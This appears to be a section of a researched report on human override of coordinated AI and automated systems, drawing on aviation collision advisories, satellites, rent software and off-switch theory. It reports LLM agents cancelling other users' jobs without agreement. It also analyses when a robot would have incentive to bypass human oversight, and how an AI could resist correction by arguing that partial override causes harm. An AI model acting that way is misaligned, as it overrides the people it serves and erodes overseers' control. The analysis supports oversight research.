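Some researchers are moving to tasks in which neither partner has time to think. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) describes a task in which one partner fires a simulated spacecraft's main engine and the other fires its side thrusters. The agents train with simulated partners that have human-like reaction delays. The early results come from simulation, and a study with people is still to follow.

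### When agents learn from each other's interruptions

The agents in these experiments stop learning before they meet a new partner. If agents keep learning, one person's interventions can change how the whole group behaves. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Both cars learn to travel fast and keep a safe distance. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes control and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow too closely because this keeps the traffic moving. When Adam later needs to brake on a snowy road, he can't brake safely.

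Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong earlier defined safe interruptibility for a single agent, which should learn the same behaviour whether or not people interrupt it. Their definition depends on the agent's best policy, but when there are several agents, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore set two different requirements. Interruptions must not stop the agents from repeatedly trying every action in every situation, and what an agent learns from a given situation and action must not depend on how often interruptions occur.

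They prove that agents meet both requirements if each one observes everyone's actions and learns the value of the combination. The proof also requires that the learning rule not use the probability of interruption and that the agents keep exploring enough to make up for the interruptions. Observing everyone's actions lets an agent tell that a poor result followed from its partner's unusual action.

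Agents that track only their own actions can fail even in a matching game as simple as Boutilier's. Suppose agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and B currently prefers 1 but explores with probability ε, choosing at random between the two. With probability θ, a person interrupts B and makes it choose 1. When A chooses 0, it scores only if nobody interrupts B and B happens to explore and pick 0, which has probability

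(1 − θ)ε/2.

If B explores 20% of the time, choosing 0 works for A 10% of the time without interruptions, but only 1% of the time when people interrupt B on 90% of steps. So A learns a lower value for 0, even though the rules of the game haven't changed.

The remedy is to tell every agent, at the end of each step, whether any agent was interrupted, and to exclude interrupted steps from learning. In the example, A's success rate on the remaining steps is 10% however often people interrupt. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this works under assumptions that include a fully visible environment and a finite number of situations. Their proof covers agents that store values in a table, and they leave neural networks to later work.

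The guarantee protects what the agents learn, but not the outcome of the interrupted step. If a person forces B to choose 1 while A chooses 0, the agents still fail to match on that step. Agents that discard every interrupted step also miss the chance to learn how to compensate for interruptions. This conflicts with Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's approach, which adjusts advice to account for likely overrides. Ignoring interruptions makes sense when they are temporary and the agents should not learn to prevent them, but it is less suitable when people will keep intervening and the other agents need to adapt. Even with the remedy, interruptions can steer the agents towards one of several equally good conventions by making some situations come up more often than others.

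### Language-model agents that serve different people

Agents based on language models usually coordinate by exchanging messages and reading shared files. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well they do this when each agent works for a different person. In each of the study's 77 scenarios, several users drew on one limited resource, such as a clinic's calendar. The study used five models and compared a single agent that served everyone, called the coordinator, with a team in which each user had a separate agent.

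In the shared-budget task, 4 to 16 researchers each wanted an agent to run a list of computing jobs overnight, but the budget was too small for all the jobs. The score is the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the best possible total. The table gives average results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in three of the four tasks, when the agents on a team could exchange messages.

| Task | What the score measures | Coordinator | Team |
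|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging software changes | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent clinic appointments | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth task, personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

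Letting agents message each other doesn't always improve coordination. The Opus 5 team reached only 7% in the budget task when its agents couldn't exchange messages. But in the clinic, where all agents could read shared patient notes, the team did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%).

Larger teams also had many agents that did nothing. As teams in the budget task grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for one of OpenAI's models. Adding an agent to direct the others raised the Claude teams' scores at every team size.

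Agents based on OpenAI's GPT models and on Qwen3.8-max also often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without agreement, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had better group scores than runs of the same scenario without it, though the users whose jobs were cancelled or shrunk probably did not benefit. Cancelling a minor job may have freed part of the budget for a more valuable one. The agents that interfered may also have been more active overall, which would raise the score in other ways.

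The personal assistant task shows how a team can act on outdated information. In 94% to 99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the user's special request, but the agent had read the request in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the final step until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the check.

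This study tests what happens when several agents divide control among themselves. The coordinator had all the users' requests in one place, so its advantage partly reflects better information. The study doesn't test human override, because no person edited, paused or rejected one agent's work while the others continued. The game experiments and the naval game with two AI advisers don't test it either. None of these studies compares a working team of agents both with the same team under a person's selective override and with people working without agents.

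### A reviewer who reverts one of two matching changes

Such an override could go wrong in software, as in this invented example. An online shop's checkout program sends the price of each order to a billing program. Both use dollars, and rounding errors make 10 of every 1,000 payments wrong by a cent. One AI agent changes the checkout program to send whole cents, and another changes the billing program to expect them. A human reviewer accepts the first change but reverts the second because the new billing code is hard to read.

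| Checkout sends | Billing expects | Charge for a $25 order | Correct payments per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cents | Cents | $25.00 | 1,000 |
| Dollars | Dollars | $25.00 | 990 |
| Cents | Dollars | $2,500.00 | 0 |
| Dollars | Cents | $0.25 | 0 |

If the shop would have kept using dollars without the agents, the reviewer's decision is worse than both full deference and full manual control. This is a mismatch loss, and it doesn't depend on whether the objection was reasonable. Even if the new billing code had a serious fault, reverting it alone would break every payment, while reverting both changes would restore the 990 correct payments.

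Accepting one change without the other does so much harm that even rare overrides can cancel the benefit. If a reviewer judges each change separately and accepts each with the same probability, the earlier formula gives a worse average result than the old software unless that probability is above about 99.5%. At 99%, the shop would average about 980 correct payments per 1,000. A reviewer who sees that the changes belong together would normally accept or reject both, avoiding the problem.

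Programming tools may not reveal the link between the two changes. The changes are in different files, so reverting one causes no merge conflict, and each program can pass its own tests because each works correctly by itself. A test that sends a payment through both programs would catch the error before customers were overcharged, though the shop would still lose some time.

Other agents may already have built on the checkout change. Suppose a third agent is writing a refund program and has read a message that prices are now in cents. If the reviewer notices the faulty payments and reverts the checkout change as well, checkout and billing match again, but the refund program still uses cents. A customer who returns a $25 order would get $2,500 back if the billing program treats the refund amount as dollars. As with the personal assistants, messaging the third agent about the revert would help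 only if the agent processed the message before finishing its work.

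## Cases in which people were right to override

The shop's payments failed because a reviewer rejected one of two matching changes. But if both agents had worked from last year's price list, their programs would have matched and still charged customers the wrong amount. Coordination makes the parts of a plan fit together, but it doesn't test whether the plan is sound. Every part may depend on the same false reading, leave out the same fact or serve a bad aim. In those cases, an override can improve the outcome even if the parts no longer fit together.

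### Permitted exceptions in aviation

The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) advises crews to respond to a resolution advisory immediately unless complying would endanger the flight, or they can definitely see the aircraft that caused the advisory and keep clear of it. Warnings of a stall, windshear (a sudden change in the wind) or high ground ahead take precedence over an advisory, because a manoeuvre that avoids the other aircraft may still create another danger, such as flying towards a hillside.

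The FAA's exception for sightings applies only when the crew has no doubt that the aircraft they see is the one behind the advisory and that it poses no danger. This is still more permissive than Eurocontrol's analysis of its pilot survey, which did not count a sighting as a valid reason for not following an advisory.

Most of these exceptions allow a crew not to follow an advisory, but don't allow them to do the opposite. The FAA advises against flying opposite to an advisory on a controller's instruction alone, and Malaysia's aviation authority, CAAM, tells crews not to manoeuvre opposite to one. But a terrain warning can require a crew to do so. A crew told to descend towards a ridge has to pull up, even though the other aircraft may also be climbing, because the ridge is the more certain danger.

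Crews can also switch off resolution advisories in advance and keep only traffic advisories. The FAA accepts that this may be justified at airports where an airline has found a high risk of inappropriate advisories. Other aircraft's computers don't coordinate with an aircraft in this mode, so their advisories don't depend on its crew complying. The crew gives up much of the system's protection but avoids the risk of one aircraft following a coordinated advisory while the other doesn't.

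### A false altitude that both computers share

The FAA warns that if an aircraft's transponder receives a wrong altitude, the error spreads to other aircraft's collision avoidance systems and to air traffic control. In an invented example, aircraft A is at 10,000 feet, 800 feet below aircraft B. A faulty instrument makes A report 10,900 feet, and A's own computer uses the same figure. Both computers therefore place A 100 feet above B, and their coordinated instructions are for A to climb and B to descend. Suppose each crew that complies climbs or descends 400 feet before the aircraft pass.

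| Who complies | Height of A | Height of B | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews | 10,400 feet | 10,400 feet | 0 feet |
| Only A | 10,400 feet | 10,800 feet | 400 feet |
| Only B | 10,000 feet | 10,400 feet | 400 feet |
| Neither crew | 10,000 feet | 10,800 feet | 800 feet |

The advisories are perfectly coordinated, and full deference is the worst option. Any override helps, whichever crew makes it.

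The crews would find it very hard to recognise this in time. A controller's screen would show the same false altitude, so the only independent check would be to look out of the window, and it is hard to judge another aircraft's height by eye, as it was at Überlingen.

### The false alerts near Reagan National Airport

On 1 March 2025, several airliners approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received false collision alerts. The FAA said there was no conflicting traffic, according to AirlineGeeks' *Cruz Reveals Cause of False Traffic Alerts*. One crew received an alert at about 1,200 feet and told controllers that "there was something diving straight onto us", according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

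Officials partly disagree about the cause. Senator Ted Cruz told a Senate hearing that the Navy and the Secret Service had been testing counter-drone equipment in the radio band that TCAS uses, despite FAA warnings against it. FlightGlobal reported that Chris Rocheleau, then the FAA's acting head, confirmed this account. The Secret Service denied involvement.

In April, Representatives Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) said the FAA had told congressional staff that its analysis of radio signals traced the alerts to a Secret Service system at a nearby Defense Department site. The FAA had approved the system within certain limits, but determined that the Secret Service had run it outside those limits and without the required notice. The two members counted ten false resolution advisories and three go-arounds, in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs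 away, during the first week of March. They did not say how many crews followed their advisories.

If every crew had obeyed, there would probably have been more go-arounds. Under FAA guidance, a crew should go around if an advisory leaves them unable to continue a stable approach, so there might have been up to ten instead of three. Each would have put an aircraft back into crowded airspace. Once a crew has started to follow an advisory and told the controller, the controller is not responsible for separating that aircraft from other traffic or the ground until it is back on an approved path. A false advisory to descend would have been more dangerous at low altitude, although TCAS II is designed to withhold such advisories very near the ground.

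If every crew had ignored the advisories, they would have avoided these harms, and there would have been no mismatch loss because there was no second aircraft. Judged by the outcome, overriding was better than full deference.

That doesn't mean a crew should have overridden an advisory given what they knew at the time. If ignoring a genuine advisory does on average 1,000 times as much harm as obeying a false one, a crew should ignore an advisory only if they are more than 99.9% sure it is false. The FAA notes that crews may be unable to tell in real time whether an advisory is valid. The exception for sightings would not have helped, because a crew can't identify an aircraft that doesn't exist. The alerts also came only about a month after the fatal collision near the same airport.

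Engineers outside the cockpit had a better override. They could trace the interference and have the transmitter switched off, which would remove the false input for every aircraft at once and leave the advisories working for real traffic.

### Rent software that allegedly discouraged overrides

Everyone involved in the aviation cases wants the aircraft to miss each other, but people affected by a pricing system may want opposite things. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential lease data, which its software used to recommend rents to all of them. The department argued that this aligned rival landlords' prices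 and harmed renters.

The amended complaint, published on govinfo, alleges that RealPage made recommendations easier to accept than to reject. A property manager could accept many at once but had to reject each one individually and give a specific business reason. A RealPage adviser reviewed these reasons and took disagreements to the manager's superior. By default, an automatic setting accepted any recommendation that changed a rent by no more than 3% in a day or 8% in a week. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to turn the setting on with limits of 0%, so that the advisers would later only have to persuade them to widen the limits.

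Landlords often overrode RealPage's recommendations, at least by the company's own measure. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final price was within 1% of it, and by that standard landlords accepted 40% to 50% of recommendations for new leases from 2017 to mid-2023. But more than 85% of final prices were within 5% of the recommendation, so a system can largely determine prices even when its acceptance rate looks low.

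Whether these overrides made things worse depends on whose outcomes you count. In an invented example, two landlords each own 100 flats. Each would charge $2,000 a month without the software, and the software recommends $2,100 to both.

| Rents charged | First landlord's income | Second landlord's income | Flats let | Average rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both $2,100 | $199,500 | $199,500 | 190 | $2,100 |
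| First $2,000, second $2,100 | $200,000 | $191,100 | 191 | $2,048 |
| Both $2,000 | $192,000 | $192,000 | 192 | $2,000 |

When only the first landlord overrides the software, the second does worse than if both had followed it or both had made their own decisions. The first landlord gains slightly, and tenants pay less on average than if both landlords had followed the software. A study that measured only the landlords' combined income would count the override as a loss of $7,900 a month compared with both following the software.

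A real manager who overrides the software's rent recommendation doesn't necessarily help tenants, because the manager may set the rent higher than recommended. Tenants had no power to override the recommendations.

A federal judge approved a settlement in the Justice Department's case against RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026). Under the announced terms, the company would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). RealPage may not hinder landlords from rejecting or overriding a recommendation, or reward them for accepting one, and landlords must set their own limits for automatic acceptance. The order lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four, and a monitor will check compliance for at least the first three. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit, sent the department a critique of the terms in February 2026.

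Other claims have continued. The Justice Department proposed settlements with the property managers Willow Bridge in July 2026 and Pinnacle in September, and it explains the Pinnacle settlement in its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026). A group of states has asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement makes their own claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In a separate class action by renters, a court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling defendants deny wrongdoing. The court has not decided who was right, according to the settlement's official website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*), so the claims about how the software affected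 rents remain allegations.

Besides relying on overrides, the federal settlement bars RealPage, with limited exceptions, from using competitors' confidential data to calculate recommendations, and it restricts the data RealPage can use to train its models. If all landlords start from the same inflated figure and trim it by a few per cent, their overrides leave most of the increase in place.

### The off-switch game

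The AI safety paper *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have reason to let a person override it. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know exactly how valuable a particular action would be to them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off has a value of 0.

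Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the robot waits for a person who always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 8 on average. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e. The last column of the table shows a robot that is certain the action is worth 10.

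| What the robot does | Uncertain robot | Certain robot |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 4 | 10 |
| Waits for a person who never errs | 8 | 10 |
| Waits for a person who errs 10% of the time | 6.8 | 9 |
| Waits for a person who errs 40% of the time | 3.2 | 6 |

If the person errs less than a third of the time, the uncertain robot does better by waiting. The certain robot has reason to bypass anyone who ever errs, even if its certainty is misplaced.

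This constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. In their model, a person allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

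Here π′(U) is how quickly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the action's true value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person's interventions were random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference has limits, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also find that a robot becomes less useful if it is made more uncertain than the evidence justifies, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. A later paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), finds that, under several models of human error, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about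 what the person wants.

Even a robot that knew someone's preferences perfectly could need an off switch because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, it might lack a fact the person has and choose a course the person knows to be disastrous. The crew who can see the ridge are in that person's position.

### When obedience does better than the machine's own judgement

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order, and serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones. The robot infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far. If its model of the person is correct, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and better if the person ever makes mistakes. The gain is eventually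 larger when the person is less reliable, but the robot also takes longer to learn their preferences.

A robot that always obeys can do better than one that sometimes disobeys when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. For instance, a pricing program that used only income and occupancy would treat a manager's decision to spare a struggling tenant as an error. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features, a robot that was missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it should have, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

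Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often its own method would have led it to follow a person's first order. A robot with a correct model should nearly always follow that order. If the rate is lower, the robot probably lacks a relevant feature and should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

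The two analyses support a person's right to intervene, but they don't show whether it is safe to override only part of a coordinated plan. In the off-switch game, the person can only allow or stop the whole action. Milli and colleagues mostly study steps that don't affect each other, so an order about one step can't make another worse.

### Coordination as a reason to limit overrides

Mismatch loss does not by itself justify limiting people's power to override. The argument for a limit is that when a plan's parts depend on each other, a person who changes one part will probably do harm. This assumes that the plan is worth completing, which the person is supposed to check.

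The earlier formula for random overriding shows how much depends on that assumption. If people carry out a share θ of the plan, the average result beats full deference whenever

M − D > θI.

When an AI's plan is bad enough, even clumsy overrides reduce the damage. For example, at 90% adherence and a penalty of 4 for mixing human and AI decisions, overriding at random improves on full deference if full manual control would score more than 3.6 points higher. The scores must also reflect what people value, because a system with the wrong aim could calculate a high score for a plan that harms them.

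An AI system could resist correction by arguing that selective override makes outcomes worse. It could truthfully warn that blocking one step would ruin the others, but this would be equally true of a harmful plan with interdependent steps. The warning can help people decide what else to stop, but it isn't evidence that the plan should continue. A system that benefited from avoiding interruption might favour plans that would do more harm if interrupted.

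Extending the off-switch example shows why the objection to piecemeal changes still applies. Suppose the robot's action has two parts, and carrying out only one is worth −15. A person who judges each part separately and errs 10% of the time on each will sometimes block just one. Waiting for that person is worth about 3.7, less than the 4 from acting at once, so even a robot designed only to help would have reason to bypass them. If the person can only allow or stop the whole action and errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6.8, so the robot still has reason to wait. Letting people edit parts of a plan can therefore weaken such a robot's incentive to accept oversight.

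A person can keep full authority to stop a plan without altering its parts one by one. When mixing human and AI decisions makes outcomes worse, overriding at random is never better on average than the better of full deference and full manual control. Someone who doubts the plan's aim therefore usually does better to reject all of it.

Stopping everything isn't always possible or best. Two aircraft can't pause in the air, and neither crew can cancel the other's advisory. Stopping a plan halfway leaves some steps done and others undone, and that mixture may be harmful. A person may also know something about one part that the system doesn't, as the car-parts merchants did about growing products, and rejecting the whole plan would waste what the system got right. Some mixtures beat both alternatives, as the modified five-state example did. These are reasons to choose carefully between stopping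 a plan and changing it, but they don't require people to give up the power to stop it.

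## Designs and rules for overriding systems that coordinate

People can keep the power to override a coordinated system without having to work out on the spot everything else that needs to change, because designers and regulators can settle part of that in advance. The main designs differ in what happens to the rest of the plan when a person rejects one part of it.

| Design | What happens to the other actions | Main cost | Best evidence so far |
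|---|---|---|---|
| One authority at a time | Everyone follows the same source, so the actions still match | A mistake by that source affects everyone | Accident investigations, satellite operations |
| Automatic execution | They go ahead unless someone actively intervenes | People who take over have less time and may lose track of settings | Computer and flight simulators |
| Override of the whole plan | They stop or revert together | Good parts go out with bad ones | Aviation practice, theory |
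| Override as information | The system recalculates them | The system may misread the person's reason | Simulations of a single robot |
| Planned transfer of control | They wait or change while a person decides | Delay | One office system, theory |
| Showing the consequences | The person decides with the links in view | Time and attention | Very little |

### One authority at a time

The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* is the British text of Europe's common rule on collision avoidance advisories. Crews must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory, and they must comply promptly if it changes.

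Under the same rule, once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller becomes responsible for separation again only after acknowledging that the crew is back on its clearance, or after issuing a new clearance that the crew acknowledges.

The controller's part of the rule applies only once the pilot's report gets through. Until then, the controller can contradict the advisory without breaking the rule, and the only protection is the crew's duty to follow the advisory anyway. At Überlingen, the controller didn't hear the Boeing crew's report.

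The rule's benefit is hard to measure because nobody can rerun European air traffic without it. The rule hasn't ended contrary manoeuvres. In 2011, when international rules already gave advisories priority, the crew of the small jet over Switzerland descended against an advisory to climb.

When a single authority decides, its mistakes go uncorrected. If both aircraft's computers rely on the same false altitude, following their advisories can be the most dangerous choice. The rule lets a crew refuse an advisory they can't safely follow, but the ban on manoeuvring opposite to an advisory has no written exception. To climb instead, a crew told to descend towards a ridge would have to rely on the captain's general authority to depart from the rules when safety requires it.

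### Satellites that take turns

Satellite operators face a similar problem, but they usually have hours or days to solve it. When two satellites are due to pass close together, either operator can change its satellite's orbit. If both do so without telling each other, their manoeuvres may cancel out.

In March 2021 the US Space Force warned OneWeb, a satellite internet company, about one of its newly launched satellites. SpaceNews reported that, according to OneWeb, the first estimates had the satellite passing about 60 metres from one of SpaceX's Starlink satellites on 3 April, with a 1.3% chance of collision. Starlink satellites can avoid collisions automatically, and OneWeb's satellite was about to move as well.

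The two companies gave different accounts of what followed. SpaceX's director of satellite policy sent a chronology to the FCC, the US communications regulator (Goldman, 2021). Starlink satellites normally move about 12 hours before the closest approach, and SpaceX wanted to wait for better tracking data. OneWeb needed more time to plan a manoeuvre, so it decided to move its own satellite. According to the chronology, OneWeb then asked SpaceX to switch off automatic avoidance on the Starlink satellite, and SpaceX agreed.

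OneWeb's head of government affairs, Chris McLaughlin, first told The Verge that SpaceX had disabled the system so that OneWeb's satellite could move safely, which fits SpaceX's account. But he later told The Wall Street Journal that SpaceX had said it couldn't do anything to avoid a collision and had switched the system off for that reason. SpaceX called this inaccurate and told the FCC that OneWeb had offered to retract it. OneWeb denied making the offer and stood by its story.

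In both accounts, the automatic system was off while OneWeb manoeuvred, so only one satellite was free to move. The satellites passed more than a kilometre apart. The arrangement may not have prevented a collision, because SpaceX said the risk had fallen below the threshold for a manoeuvre before OneWeb made one. SpaceX also said OneWeb had acknowledged understating the uncertainty in its satellite's predicted path, which affected the early estimates. Switching off the whole function may also have added risk, since the Starlink satellite presumably couldn't have avoided a third object automatically in the meantime.

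A standing agreement on who moves avoids the need to negotiate each time. Under an agreement NASA and SpaceX signed in 2021, Starlink satellites move and NASA's hold their course unless SpaceX tells NASA otherwise. The risk is that the side responsible for moving fails to act. In 2019 the European Space Agency moved one of its satellites away from a Starlink satellite after the estimated collision risk rose. SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had kept its operator from seeing messages about the higher risk, according to The Space Review. If the European Space Agency had promised not to move, such a fault could have left both satellites on course for each other.

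SpaceX now often divides responsibility for avoiding collisions by time, according to its report to the FCC (SpaceX, 2026). When another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, that operator deals with the risk well in advance, and SpaceX takes over as the encounter approaches. If the other satellite hasn't moved far enough, Starlink can still act. Both operators therefore get a chance to prevent the collision without acting at the same time.

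This works only if whoever moves second knows what the first has done. SpaceX complains that many operators don't share their satellites' predicted paths, share them too late or publish implausible ones. Some operators move their satellites at short notice without telling anyone. A Starlink satellite that responds to an outdated path could undo a manoeuvre that would have worked.

Coordination by phone and email doesn't scale as more satellites manoeuvre autonomously, according to a set of NASA slides. Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May 2026, or about 1,140 a day. They now move when the estimated chance of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, compared with an industry standard of 1 in 10,000. As an alternative to phone and email, NASA and Starlink jointly tested coordination between two automated operators, using Starling, NASA's swarm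 of four small satellites. The first step was to create a reliable way to signal which operator was responsible for moving, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA and SpaceX work to improve coordination of space traffic* (2025).

Automating the signal doesn't settle when software should be allowed to move a satellite. Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, argues that crossing a risk threshold shouldn't be enough, because the probability is an estimate that depends on tracking quality and assumptions about the objects. OneWeb and SpaceX disagreed about the risk in 2021 for this kind of reason.

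### Automatic execution

Many crews who fail to follow an advisory respond too weakly or not at all. Some Airbus aircraft can therefore follow advisories on autopilot, as Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes. A traffic advisory arms the function and a resolution advisory engages it. The autopilot aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the range the advisory allows, and later steers back towards the altitude the crew had selected. The crew can disconnect it and fly the manoeuvre by hand at any time.

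Automatic execution preserves the crew's right to override an advisory but makes compliance the default. When the autopilot follows advisories, the crew must act deliberately to refuse one, whereas a crew flying by hand overrides an advisory by doing nothing.

SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, a 2011 study from Europe's air traffic research programme, used simulated encounters to estimate how much automatic responses could help. It assumed that 20% of crews flying by hand ignore their advisories and that the rest respond exactly as TCAS II expects. Under those assumptions, the risk ratio was 32.3%. The table shows the ratio when every aircraft with TCAS II responds automatically, accelerating at a quarter of gravity.

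| Delay before the autopilot responds | Same crews still refuse | All crews leave it on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 30.3% | 11.6% |
| 4 seconds | 30.9% | 12.5% |
| 5 seconds | 33.0% | 15.5% |
| 7 seconds | 38.6% | 22.9% |

With a four-second delay, faster and more accurate flying lowers the ratio by only 1.4 percentage points. Persuading the remaining crews to comply lowers it by another 18.4 points. Automation can increase the risk if it is slow and the same crews keep refusing. TCAS II is designed for pilots who respond to the first advisory in five seconds and to later changes within 2.5 seconds, but the autopilot simulated with a five-second delay took five seconds for both.

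The simulations assume that crews will leave the function on, but tests with pilots raise doubts about that. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) summarises experiments in which airline pilots flew a simulator in a busy stream of arrivals into Dallas–Fort Worth. The researchers urged the pilots to use their best judgement. On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of each advisory's duration, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs.

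Automatic execution increased full compliance overall, but it greatly reduced compliance with advisories to make a "crossing climb", in which an aircraft climbs through the other aircraft's altitude. Such an advisory can look like an instruction to fly towards the danger, so pilots may be especially inclined to take over.

*Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) reports similar results from an earlier experiment, in which pilots let the automation fly the manoeuvre in 83% of runs. When they disconnected it, the advisory had usually been confusing or a controller had given a conflicting instruction. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) also found that pilots disengaged the automation in some of the situations where pilots had historically not complied when flying by hand.

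Refusals that follow a controller's conflicting instruction are among the most dangerous, as at Überlingen. If crews who would merely have been slow accept the automation, but those given a contradictory instruction do not, many of the most harmful mismatches will remain. The fall to 12.5% in SESAR's simulations is therefore probably too optimistic.

Airbus reports better results from real flights. In an analysis of more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights, crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. Airbus promotes the function, and its article omits the number of advisories. Crews didn't necessarily ignore the other 9%, since they may have disconnected the autopilot and followed the advisory by hand. When Airbus published these results, in or before 2022, airlines had activated the function on only slightly more than 30% of A320-family and A330 aircraft.

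Automating the manoeuvre can also cause problems afterwards. Pritchett reports that pilots struggled to remember their earlier autopilot settings once the conflict was over. They also seemed to forget speed or altitude instructions from the controller that the automatic response had in effect erased.

With a fast automatic response, TCAS II could issue advisories later and avoid some unnecessary ones. SESAR simulated advisories that came three seconds later, with an autopilot that reacted within two seconds. Risk was still about 60% lower than with manual flying if everyone complied. In one encounter, however, the later advisory sent the aircraft in the opposite direction and reduced the vertical gap from 1,200 feet to 50. Later advisories would also leave less time for crews to take over.

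### Overriding or stopping the whole plan

SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, which sets requirements for the autopilot function, allows a crew to interrupt the automatic response to a resolution advisory. But the system must not let them block that response in advance while TCAS II continues to issue resolution advisories. A crew that doesn't want to follow these advisories has to switch them off and keep only traffic advisories, which SESAR considers safer than ignoring advisories that may be coordinated with another aircraft.

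Rejecting a whole plan can also avoid a mismatch outside aviation, if the other participants know it has been rejected. But stopping is a safe way to reject it only if there is a safe state to stop in.

Suppose AI agents are moving a company's payroll to a new bank. One agent closes the old account and another opens the new one.

| Order of the steps | Stop before either step | Stop between the steps | Stop after both |
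|---|---|---|---|
| Close old account, then open new one | Staff get paid | No account to pay from | Staff get paid |
| Open new account, then close old one | Staff get paid | Staff get paid | Staff get paid |

Both orders lead to the same result if nobody intervenes, so a test under full deference wouldn't reveal a difference. Only the second lets a person stop the agents at any time without harm, because it keeps the old arrangement working until the new one is ready. Designers can often make stopping safer this way.

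Some tasks have no such order. Two aircraft on a collision course can't hold still, and an agent can't unsend an email. In those cases a stop button has to trigger an action, such as steering to a safe distance or sending a correction, and designers have to coordinate that action too. A stop signal can also reach agents at different times. If it takes a minute to reach the last agent, that agent spends the minute working with partners that have already stopped.

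Evidence for this design comes mainly from theory and aviation practice. SESAR says simulations and operational monitoring support its preference for switching advisories off, but no comparable test exists for teams of AI agents.

### Override as information

A person's objection may reveal something the system doesn't know. The system can work out what the objection implies and plan again, instead of replacing one action and leaving the rest. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions*, developed a method for this. In their example, a pilot who knows there is an aircraft to the left hears a controller suggest turning left. The pilot should consider what would make that suggestion sensible, such as high ground ahead.

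In their model, a robot can't observe everything about its surroundings, so it assigns a probability to each possible situation. When a person suggests an action, the robot asks how likely that suggestion would be in each situation and adjusts the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new probability of situation s ∝ P(suggestion | s) × old probability of s.

The robot has to assign a value to P(suggestion | s) without having studied the person. One version of the method assumes the person shares the robot's goal and knows the situation. With probability τ, the person suggests what the robot would do in that situation. Otherwise, the person suggests one of the other actions at random.

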